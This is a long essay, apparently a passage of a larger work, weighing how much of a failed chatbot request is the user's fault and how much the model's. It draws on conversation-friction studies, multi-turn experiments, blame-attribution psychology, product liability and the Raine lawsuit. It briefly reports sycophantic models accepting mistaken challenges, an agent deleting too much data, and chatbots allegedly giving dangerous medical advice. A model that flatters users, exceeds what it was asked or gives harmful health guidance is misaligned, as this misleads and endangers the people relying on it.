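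If shared cases are counted for both sides, the user contributed to 61.4% of the cases of friction (19.4% + 42.0%) and the model to 80.6% (38.6% + 42.0%). The user was the sole cause in about a third of the cases they contributed to (19.4/61.4), compared with a little less than half for the model (38.6/80.6).

The large share of underspecification fits the requests themselves, which tended to be vague. Claude also rated their specificity from 1 to 6. The average was 2.7, and the most common score was 2, which means a general direction that lacks precision. People were somewhat more specific when more was at stake.

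### How reliable are the labels?

To check Claude's labels, Shao and colleagues hand-labelled ten conversations per question from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Claude's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, so they revised the questions until all the labels matched. This is a weak test, because a labeller that gets one conversation in ten wrong would still get all ten right about 35% of the time, even on conversations that hadn't been used to revise the questions.

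Anthropic warns that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which are less casual. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read those conversations.

The question about the source of friction is also ambiguous. It gives "underspecified prompt" as an example of a problem on the user's side and "lacks context" as one on the AI's side. A request for a wedding speech that does not name the couple fits both descriptions. This overlap makes the percentages in the table less exact than they look.

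A failed conversation can look successful if the user believes a false answer and the labelling model also misses the error, or if the user leaves out an important symptom, as many participants in the Oxford trial did, and accepts the reply. Counting these cases could increase the share of failures attributed to the user or the share attributed to the AI.

The study did not measure users' experience, so the 61% figure does not describe beginners in particular. It covers one company's chatbot and excludes that company's agents, such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, does consider what users know. It found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, but this does not show whose input caused the failures.

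### What users did next

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users acted to fix the problem, for example by correcting the model or pasting in text it could not open. In the rest, they left the problem to the model or moved on.

Shao and colleagues also used Claude to judge whether the friction led to progress. Conversations ended productively 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for a simpler output, and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error.

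The researchers describe rewording a prompt without changing the underlying request as less successful, and 19.8% of the conversations in which users did this ended unproductively. The size of the difference is unclear because the other figures measure good endings. At most 18.5% of the conversations with a challenge can have ended unproductively, and the true figure is probably lower because some had mixed results. Still, the finding fits the experiment with student programmers, who often got stuck when they reworded a prompt without adding the missing fact.

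The 81.5% success rate probably would not hold for a beginner who started challenging every answer. People usually challenge a model's reasoning because they have noticed something wrong with it, which often takes some knowledge of the subject. A sycophantic model might also accept a mistaken challenge, and the labelling model could count that as progress.

### When the details arrive one at a time

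In the largest category of failures, a vague request led the model to misread what the user wanted. Experiments can separate the effect of the request from the model's own misreading by presenting the same facts to a model in different ways.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a school maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the target, his speed and the melting rate in later messages. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

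The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and summarising documents. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details arrived gradually. When the models received all the details as a list in a single message, they scored 95% as well as with the original instruction. The list therefore contained nearly everything the models needed, and most of the loss came from how they handled a conversation.

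The models tended to answer too early, guessing at missing details. When those details arrived, the models often built on their earlier answers instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. In a smaller test on four of the tasks, repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when given the complete instruction at the start.

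Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem in both models tested for this. A user who remembers a detail after sending the first message may therefore get better results by starting a new conversation with everything in one prompt.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the failures to how users express themselves. They point out that the simulated users were passive and did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, though a real person might. In their version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%. They argue that better training alone cannot close the gap, because people leave out information the model needs.

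Their own remedy is evidence against that argument. They had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. The second model had general rules for interpreting users but no extra facts about the task, so the conversations must already have contained much of what GPT-5.2 needed.

Better training can also close much of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask for missing details, and then answer as they would if they had received everything in one message. On school maths problems, this recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, even though the simulated users still gave details piece by piece. It is not yet clear whether the method works as well for larger models or real users.

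Newer models still do worse when the details arrive gradually. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on the same six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Users Change Their Minds* that eight models solved fewer tasks when the user revised the request along the way than when the user gave the final version all at once. Details the user had withdrawn still influenced the answers.

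These experiments mostly use simulated users, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used medical questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on a patient's first question to 59 two questions later. Some of that drop may be because follow-up questions can be harder.

The user's wording matters for some systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested chatbots that look up documents before answering. For some of them, much of the loss in performance appeared once the researchers turned a complete question into a list of clues, even when they sent the whole list in one message.

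### When a clear prompt fails

A model can also fail when the prompt is clear and complete. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The same models averaged 86% when a group counted as solved only if a model got all 16 answers right, with four tries at each of the four versions.

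These rates probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results are weaker evidence about how models handle text. People also made mistakes. Individual testers got 91% of the questions right, which is below the best models' score on a single try.

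The cheaper models were much less consistent. GPT-6 Luna got 75% of the questions right on a single try but solved only 26% of the groups. Based on the published scores, four tries at the same question would give a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 24% of the questions with GPT-6 Luna, but on only 0.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test.

A user of the weaker model who suspects a bad prompt could therefore resend it a few times before rewording it. If the same prompt sometimes works, its wording was not the only cause of the failure.

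### Why the but-for test cannot pick one cause

Lawyers and philosophers often use the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when there is only one possible cause, but it cannot be used to choose between a user's vague request and the model's failure to clarify it.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a letter cancelling her gym membership but doesn't mention that her contract requires two months' notice. The chatbot assumes one month and puts the wrong end date in the letter, and the gym rejects it. The date would have been right if she had mentioned the notice period or if the chatbot had asked about it. If a cause is anything without which the failure would not have happened, her omission and the chatbot's failure to ask are both causes, and this test gives no way to rank them.

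The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose the chatbot would have miscounted the months even if it had known the notice period. The letter would still have been wrong if the user had mentioned the notice period, or if the chatbot had counted correctly without knowing it. Either fault alone was enough to spoil the letter, so neither passes the test.

Li and colleagues ran something close to a but-for test on real models. They selected 157 conversations in which a model had failed a task that it had completed correctly when given the full instruction at once. Each task had a right or wrong answer. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", sent the same user messages again and let the model continue, repeating this for each earlier reply in turn. In 76 conversations (48.4%), at least one replacement turned the failure into a success.

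Some of these reversals may be luck, because the researchers tried several replacements per conversation and models do not always give the same answer. When they repeated 60 of the replacements, including some from other tasks, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. In a smaller check with one model, replacing a reply still improved scores by about 8 points more than rerunning the conversation.

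Where a reversal was real, the failure had two causes, and removing either would have prevented it. One was the model's earlier reply, since the user's messages had not changed. The other was the way the user gave the instruction, since the model had succeeded with the complete version.

There is no single correct figure for how often the user is the cause, because it depends on what counts as each side's mistake. In the Claude study, the model contributed to 80.6% of the cases of friction. If every failure to ask about a missing detail also counts against the model, its share rises to 99.4%, because the 18.8% of cases caused by users' underspecification alone become shared. If asking for something the model cannot do counts as the user's mistake, the user's share rises from 61.4% to 89.9%.

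Choosing between these figures requires judging what the user and the chatbot could each reasonably have done. The woman with the gym membership could have looked up the notice period in her contract. A participant in the Oxford trial who did not know that the location of the pain mattered had no such document to check, but the chatbot could have asked where the pain was.

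## Do users blame the machine, and why?

The woman whose gym rejected her cancellation letter will probably decide who was at fault without working out what she and the chatbot could each have done differently. According to a popular account, she will blame the chatbot. Researchers have tested versions of that idea since the 1990s with office software, phone apps, robots and AI, and their results conflict.

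Much of the conflict between findings comes from differences in whom researchers asked. In some experiments, people do a task and then explain their own result. In others, they imagine having caused a mishap, or they judge a stranger who caused one. People who have really failed have the most to gain from blaming something else, but experiments on them are scarce. Real-life excuses are a poor substitute, since a lawyer who blames an AI tool for invented cases is usually trying to avoid a penalty.

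### People explaining their own results

Moon and Nass published an early study in 1998 of whether people use computers as scapegoats. Serenko and Cocosila (2004) cite it in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* for the view that people tend to blame computers for their own mistakes. Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) added that this bias can weaken when people have told the computer something personal.

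Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 college students on a treasure hunt with a phone app that helped them find their way. The researchers encouraged the students to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. After the hunt, they told some students that they ranked first out of 74 players and the others that they ranked 68th. The researchers had invented both rankings and assigned them at random, so the students ranked 68th had no more reason to find fault with the app than those ranked first.

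Self-serving players would have held the app more responsible after losing and themselves more responsible after winning. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference in how responsible they held themselves came close (p = 0.06, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The experiment could easily have missed a bias because it had only about 15 people in each group. At that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology.

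The questions were also an odd way to measure blame. Jia and colleagues measured the app's part by asking whether it had "deliberately acted in the given way", and the player's part by asking whether they had felt in control of the game. A player who blamed the app for accidentally sending them down the wrong street would answer no to the first question.

The effect of winning or losing seemed to depend on personality. The less sociable students felt more in control after winning than after losing, as expected from the bias. But they saw less intention in the app after losing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they blamed it. Among the more sociable students, winning or losing made less difference or had the opposite effect.

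A larger experiment by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad provides evidence against scapegoating. According to the University of Portsmouth's *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), they gave 426 students a quiz, paired each of them with either another person or a virtual robot, and told them how well the team had done. Students with a human partner gave good news more weight than bad news when judging both their own ability and their partner's. Students with a robot weighed good and bad news about equally and ended up with more accurate beliefs about themselves.

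In *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction*, by contrast, the bias appeared as the theory predicts. A robot taught participants a physical movement and then rated their attempt to reproduce it. People tended to blame the robot when the rating was bad and to credit themselves when it was good. Some of that blame may have been fair, because the robot may have taught the movement badly. The robot also delivered the criticism, so annoyance with it could have contributed.

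None of these three experiments involved a chatbot like today's, and the researchers did not trace any failure to a particular mistake by the participant. The results can show whether people favour themselves on average, but not that anyone blamed a machine for their own error.

### People imagining that they were at fault

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports evidence of blame-shifting from three experiments with 1,259 people. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian after its owner, either themselves or someone called Alex, had set it to "Assertive" mode. They rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, on a scale from −50 (the harshest judgement) to 50. On average, people judged themselves less harshly (−32.6) than they judged Alex (−36.0).

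A gap of 3.4 points on a 100-point scale is small, especially since the ratings had a standard deviation of about 20. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person judging themselves would be more lenient about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

The evidence that people shifted responsibility to the car is indirect, because Dong and Bocian used the car's perceived agency as a stand-in for its responsibility. They asked, for instance, how well the car could feel what was happening around it. People rated the agency of their own imaginary car at 3.9 out of 7 and that of Alex's car at 3.5.

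In the second experiment, 587 people imagined that they or someone else had $10 to share with a stranger. Some read that the person had kept $8 after consulting an AI adviser called Delphi. When Delphi had called this split ethical, people judged themselves less harshly than others (−11.6 compared with −20.8). When it had called the split unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 compared with −12.9).

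People therefore excused themselves when the AI's advice supported what they had done, but not merely because an AI was present. A person who takes a chatbot's bad advice has this kind of excuse, which a person who ignores its warning lacks.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, appear to find the opposite. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a bank loan team made up of one employee and either an AI or a second employee. An audit held the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member had made it.

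Participants divided the responsibility with a slider. When they imagined themselves in the team, it ran from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"), so a higher score meant more self-blame. When they judged someone else, a higher score meant they held the human employee more responsible.

| Experiment | Person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
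| First | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Second (minor harm) | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Third | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Fourth | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Fourth | Someone called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human's score was 7 to 11 points higher with an AI partner in all these comparisons, and the second experiment found a similar gap when the harm was serious. But people took most of the responsibility only if the score was above 50, the even split.

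In the first experiment, people with an AI partner put their own share of the responsibility at 47.8, too close to 50 to distinguish from an even split. People with a human partner put theirs at 40.8, assigning most of the responsibility to their partner. People with an AI partner assigned more than half to themselves only in the third and fourth experiments.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compare people judging themselves with people judging someone else, while Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compare an AI partner with a human one. The fourth loan experiment makes both comparisons and finds both effects. With an AI partner, people gave themselves 55.6 but gave Jo 64.1, so people can accept more than half of the blame and still be easier on themselves than on a stranger in the same position.

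I would not generalise far from the loan experiments. The researchers did not preregister them, all four involve one kind of work, and nobody in them had made a mistake. Taking the blame for an imaginary loan also has no consequences. The word "responsible" is ambiguous too. A participant might believe that the AI discriminated but that only an employee can answer for it, and so move the slider towards the human without thinking the human was the cause.

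### What onlookers blame

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) examined whether people who blame a computer mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students about a medical system that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and a hiring system that rejects a qualified worker. On average, 21% of the students (about six) consistently held the computer morally responsible.

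These students were not beginners, and they were not shifting blame, because both stories said that a computer error had caused the harm. Of their reasons for blaming the computer, 96% cited its part in the chain of events, while 80% of their reasons for blaming people cited negligence or some other failure to perform as expected. Someone who says "it's the computer's fault" may therefore be describing what happened more than making a moral accusation.

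In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) found that onlookers' judgements depend heavily on who chose the harmful step. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, each from 0 to 100. The AI got 78 for blame and the user 45.

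In one version of the second experiment, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. The user's blame score was 87 and the AI's was 47. The AI's score was almost the same whether it chose only the method (74) or the goal as well (73).

Onlookers also seem to hold people to a higher standard than machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal role participants assigned to the user, but not the one they assigned to the AI.

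The story in which the user orders a crime describes malicious misuse. Most accidents with AI look more like the other story, in which the user sets a harmless goal and leaves the method open. The accountant did this when asking an agent to free up disk space, so onlookers may well blame the agent for deleting too much.

Results from other settings vary. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and a healthcare study in which they blamed human and machine about equally. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) points out that philosophers tend to regard blaming a robot as absurd, but people sometimes do it anyway. In an agricultural experiment by Stuart and Kneer, participants blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision.

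### Protecting one's self-esteem

The usual explanation for blaming a machine is that it hurts less than blaming oneself. If so, people should blame the machine more for their own failures than for a stranger's, and take the credit when things go well.

The experiments by Dong and Bocian fit the first prediction, though the effects are modest and depend on the machine having offered an excuse. In the third loan experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants how threatened their self-worth felt. Each extra point of threat on a seven-point scale was associated with participants taking about two points less responsibility. This is consistent with self-protection, but the relationship is weak. Participants did not feel significantly more threatened with an AI partner than with a human one, so threat cannot explain why they took more responsibility when working with an AI.

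People do not always take the credit for success either. Serenko and Cocosila asked 30 students to imagine themselves in four scenarios involving the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. In one, the assistant helped them find what they needed in the help menu. About half of the causes the students gave for this success were their own abilities, and the rest were the assistant or the menu. Serenko's *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), an experiment with 202 Office users, also found that people do not always credit themselves for success and blame the assistant for failure.

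People may also feel less need to protect their self-image when they work with a machine, because it is neither a witness nor a rival, as a human partner would be. This could explain why the students in the quiz experiment judged themselves more accurately with a robot partner, though Coutts and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation.

### How freely the machine seems to act

People blame a machine more when it seems to act on its own. This explanation, called perceived autonomy, does not assume that people blame machines to protect their egos.

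In the 2007 experiment, Office users blamed the assistants more for failures when the assistants were more autonomous. The 2004 pilot hints at the same pattern. People tended to blame themselves when they couldn't find something in the help menu, but to blame the assistant when it popped up unasked with a useless tip. Neither tendency was statistically significant, so the pilot alone is weak evidence.

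In *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?* (Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach, 2020), 266 people used design software to make a birthday card and then rated how responsible they and the software were for it. On a five-point scale, they gave the software 3.7 and themselves 3.2. People who thought the software had more control gave it more responsibility, but perceived control explained only about 15% of the variation in their answers. The task ended in a finished card, so participants had no failure to blame on the software.

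Autonomy can also explain why people take more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague. In the second loan experiment, participants thought that the human employee had acted more freely than the AI. Having an AI partner raised the human's responsibility by 12.2 points, and this belief statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. The researchers measured the belief but did not manipulate it, so participants may have first decided whom to hold responsible and then described that party as free.

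If perceived autonomy affects blame as much as these results suggest, users probably blame agents more than chatbots, but none of the experiments compares the two after a user's own failure.

### Seeing a mind, or a partner

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. Participants read about cases such as an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some participants read versions that gave the AI human traits, such as the name Tony and a fondness for playing the guitar. These participants saw more of a mind in the AI and blamed it more.

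When participants divided 100% of the blame among several parties, the AI's extra blame came mainly out of the company's share. When they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall, so its apparent benefit may be partly a result of making participants divide a fixed total. Even with a name and a hobby, the AI received less blame than the humans involved. Joo did not include a user among the parties, so the experiments did not test whether a friendly persona reduces the blame users receive.

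Nyilasy and colleagues also found that people saw much less of a mind in an AI partner than in a human colleague, but this difference did not explain how they divided responsibility. A human-like avatar made no difference in the birthday-card experiment either. Seeing a mind in an AI may matter more to onlookers shocked by what it did than to people working with it.

Blame may also depend on the relationship that a company's marketing suggests. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (Huang, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) compared AI assistants that people saw as partners with assistants they saw as servants. After a failure, people blamed themselves more when the assistant was a partner. The paper attributes this to "self-expansion", a feeling that the other party has become part of oneself. Drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn reduced the ill effects.

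Marketing an AI as a partner and marketing it as having a human-like mind may have opposite effects on who gets blamed. A human-like persona such as Tony leads onlookers, at least, to put more blame on the AI, while presenting the AI as a partner shifts blame towards the user.

### Not seeing what the prompt left out

Users can also blame the model in good faith because their own contribution is hard to see. In the gym letter, the woman can see the wrong date, but nothing on the page shows her that she never mentioned the notice period. Her request will also look complete when she rereads it because she knows what she meant.

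This is my own inference from how often people leave things out, and I know of no experiment that isolates it. If people blame the model because they have not noticed the omission, they should change their minds once somebody points it out, whereas under the self-esteem account they should resist.

Experience probably helps people notice gaps in a prompt. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them mock conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, a chatbot helping to plan a holiday in Hawaii recommended a hotel inside a volcano. Some participants blamed the programmers. The savvier users often blamed the person in the conversation for poor prompting, and one said the person "did not give clear parameters".

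The interviews do not show that experts accept responsibility and beginners do not. The participants were judging somebody else's conversation, so they could blame the prompt without blaming themselves. Banks also does not report how many people of each skill level blamed the prompt. Nor were the savvier users necessarily right. A lack of parameters in the prompt would not excuse a recommendation to sleep in a volcano, and Banks had written the chatbots' bad behaviour into the scenarios.

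### When people blame themselves

Contrary to the popular account, the design researcher Don Norman argued in *The Design of Everyday Things* that people often blame themselves when they cannot work a badly designed object, such as a door that doesn't show whether to push or pull. Each person assumes that everyone else can manage it and keeps quiet, so the designer never hears about the problem.

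Some people in the PowerPoint and Excel study also blamed themselves when GPT-4's instructions were false. Their case is closer to the question than most of the experiments above, because they were actually stuck and the model was at fault. They were also beginners in the relevant sense, because they could not tell whether an instruction was false or they had failed to find the right menu.

People with little confidence in their computer skills should be more likely to blame themselves when a chatbot fails. They already expect to make mistakes, and the chatbot's fluent, patient manner gives them little reason to doubt that the fault is theirs. If so, experienced users may be quicker than beginners to suspect the tool, contrary to the popular account.

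The evidence for this is slight. In the 2004 pilot, half of the answers came from people who had been in a similar situation with the Office assistants before. These people tended to give the assistant more of the credit when it helped and more of the blame when it did not. But Serenko and Cocosila do not report whether the difference was statistically significant, and Banks's savvier users showed the opposite tendency.

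### The experiment nobody has run

None of the studies described here compares beginners and experts who have really failed at something and also establishes why each of them failed.

Experimenters cannot simply give people a bad prompt, because the mistake would then be the experimenters' own. They could instead ask people to write prompts for tasks where specialists have already listed the facts a prompt must contain, as the programming teachers did for the student exercises. Showing a random half of the participants a reminder of what to include would make some prompts more complete than others, while all participants would still write their own.

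After each good or bad result, participants would say what they thought had caused it. The researchers could then add the missing fact to each failed prompt and run it several times. If the prompt worked reliably, the omission had mattered, but if it still failed, the model could not do the task even with the full information. The researchers could also show the same conversation to a stranger, to see whether the person who wrote the prompt was more forgiving than the stranger.

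The popular account would gain support if beginners blamed the model more often than experts did for failures that the missing fact would have prevented, and lose support if beginners blamed themselves as often for failures that no prompt could have prevented. Researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one in the self-driving car experiment.

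### How a wrong explanation affects the next attempt

People act on their explanations of a failure, so a wrong one can waste the next attempt. If the woman with the gym letter decides the chatbot is bad at dates, she may take the same request to another chatbot, again without mentioning the notice period. The student programmers who thought they needed the right keywords made a similar mistake when they changed their wording but still left out the same fact.

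Blaming oneself can be just as wasteful when the model is at fault. A person who believes they have overlooked a menu option will keep looking for it. Someone convinced that their prompts are the problem may spend an hour rewriting a request that the model cannot fulfil.

Self-blame can also change how people use AI, or whether they use it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, people who saw the assistant as a partner felt less capable after it failed and were less inclined to use it again. *Authorship Drift* (Park and Kim, 2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model and asked them after each exchange how capable they felt. Those who lost confidence in themselves were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly, while those who regained it asked for more feedback. Park and Kim did not study blame, but if self-blame lowers people's confidence, it could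 lead them to hand over more of the work to a model that has just failed.

In the quiz experiment, students who overrated themselves and their human partner were reluctant to switch to a new partner, even when a new one might have been better. Students with a robot partner judged it more accurately. A chatbot user who blames every failure on their own prompting could overrate the model in the same way as the first group and stay with a poor one for too long.

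When a prompt fails, sending it again is an easy way to check an explanation for the failure before acting on it. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the prompt left something out and that the model made a random error, and that incomplete prompts fail 90% of the time and complete ones 30% of the time. If the prompt fails again, the chance that something is missing rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If it fails a third time, the chance is 90%.

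The calculation leaves out tasks the model cannot do at all, which also fail every time. To tell such a task from an incomplete prompt, the user has to add information and see whether the answer improves.

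## Who should answer for a failure: the user, the employer or the maker?

Knowing why a prompt failed does not settle who should apologise, pay compensation or make changes. The person who made the mistake may have had no way to know better, and someone else may be able to prevent the next failure far more easily.

### Cause, culpability and prevention

People or companies can cause a failure, under the but-for test, without being culpable for it. They are culpable only if they fell short of what others could reasonably expect, given what they knew and could do. The party best placed to prevent the next failure is whoever can do so reliably at the lowest cost. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, call this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

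The woman whose gym rejected her cancellation letter helped cause the wrong date by not mentioning the notice period to the chatbot. If the chatbot reminded her to check her contract and she didn't, she was also a little careless. If she didn't know that gym contracts have notice periods, she is harder to fault, although her omission had the same effect.

Suppose a million people a year ask the chatbot for such letters, and 2% of them get a wrong date that costs them £50. The errors cost £1 million in total. If every user spent ten minutes reading the contract first, and their time is worth £12 an hour, the checking would cost £2 million. For £100,000, the maker might be able to train the chatbot to write "at the end of my notice period" whenever it does not know the date. The maker would then be best placed to prevent the errors, even though each user helped to cause their own.

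### The user, who chose to rely on it

Qin (2026), in *壹快评｜别把所有锅都甩给AI* ("Don't dump all the blame on AI"), argues that users should stop making excuses. Qin, an editor at the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists people who ate poisonous mushrooms after an AI identified them, or lost money because an AI got an airline's refund rules wrong. In the city of Linfen, a public-service advertisement used an AI-generated picture of a street cleaner whose broom stuck out through a rubbish bag. Qin says most of the people involved blamed the AI first, but gives no count.

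Qin compares blaming the AI to tripping with your eyes shut and complaining about the road. AI tools can make things up, and what they produce depends on the user's instructions and choices. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be held liable, and the user or the provider has to bear the consequences.

The legal point rules out holding the AI responsible, but it does not settle whether the user or the provider should be. Qin's case against the user therefore depends on the other point, that the user could have checked and did not. That is convincing for the advertisement, because the officials only had to look at the picture. It also explains why courts penalise lawyers for invented citations, which anyone can look up.

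Someone who cannot tell mushrooms apart, however, cannot check an identification by looking at the mushroom again, though they can still decline to eat it. A more realistic duty for beginners is to avoid acting on an unchecked answer when a mistake would be serious, but even this takes some knowledge. Participants in the Oxford trial, for example, had to work out how urgent their symptoms were, so they could not use the urgency to decide how far to trust the chatbot.

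Qin allows for some of this by expecting more of professionals. In Qin's view, a person with little schooling can reasonably use AI to look up everyday information about their city, but a doctor who left patients' care entirely to AI would be rash.

Brett Codes (2026) disputes the comparison with ordinary tools in *AI is not "just a tool"*, pointing out that a power drill which sometimes turned the wrong way would count as defective, and its owner would stop using it. The post is a polemic against the AI industry, and Brett Codes concedes in a footnote that a tool can be probabilistic. Weather forecasts, for example, are often wrong, yet few people call them defective. A forecaster states the odds, such as a 30% chance of rain, whereas a chatbot often gives a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Users can more easily take responsibility for a risk they know about than for one the product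 hides.

### How onlookers judge people who use AI

Most onlookers do not seem to accept AI as an excuse. Earp et al. (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people and repeated it in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced beneficial or harmful content with a standard language model, a model personalised on that person's earlier work, or no AI.

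When the content was beneficial, participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model. When it was harmful, the type of model did not significantly affect how much they blamed the user, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for harmful content made with either type of model than for harmful content made without one.

One explanation is that people give credit for skill and effort, which a personalised model partly reflects, but assign blame for the decision to release harmful content, which a person makes even if a model wrote the words. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users* (2026) proposes a framework, based on attribution theory, for how users judge themselves and how others judge them.

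Earp et al. compared types of model rather than experienced and inexperienced users, so their results do not show whether onlookers judge beginners more leniently. They also measured credit and blame only for the user, so we cannot tell from their results how people would divide the blame if an employer or a maker were involved.

### The maker, who can expect mistakes

A company that sells a product to everyone can expect some customers to use it badly. Medicine bottles have child-resistant caps because manufacturers know that some parents will leave the bottles within a child's reach. Chatbot makers also know that people leave out important facts and believe fluent answers. They can change the product for millions of users at once, while each user can change only their own habits.

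American product law partly reflects this reasoning. In California, misuse fully excuses the maker of a defective product only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise a jury can divide the fault between the maker and the user. If the jury valued the user's loss at $100,000 and found the user 30% at fault, the maker would pay $70,000.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when people ignore the maker's part in a failure. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

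One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only whether a valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, but the operators took the light to mean that it had closed, and they got much of the blame.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" can create a moral crumple zone if it makes users responsible for checking answers they have no means of checking. The term describes people who are blamed for failures they had little control over, so it does not fit a lawyer who could have looked up a citation in a minute.

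The maker's duty is hard to define for a general-purpose tool, because nobody can list everything people will type into it. If the man with bromide poisoning did not say he meant to eat the substitute, OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that he would. A chatbot that treated every chemistry question as a possible poisoning would also drive away people it could have helped.

But a maker can foresee a type of mistake without foreseeing each instance of it. People will ask about symptoms and treatments regardless of the terms of use, and some will act on the answers. Law360 has reported on two lawsuits against OpenAI over such cases. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*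 describes parents who say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. These are allegations, and what each patient typed may matter as much as it does in the bromide case.

### OpenAI's "misuse" defence

The best-known case against a chatbot's maker concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. They sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The case is about a vulnerable teenager's long conversations with a chatbot, not a user's failure to check a false answer. But OpenAI has had to state in response where it thinks a user's responsibility begins.

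In its response that November, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI added a second defence, as lawyers often do in case the first fails. It wrote that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Futurism quotes the full sentence but leaves out the condition when it describes OpenAI as arguing that the boy had used the chatbot wrong.

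OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reports.

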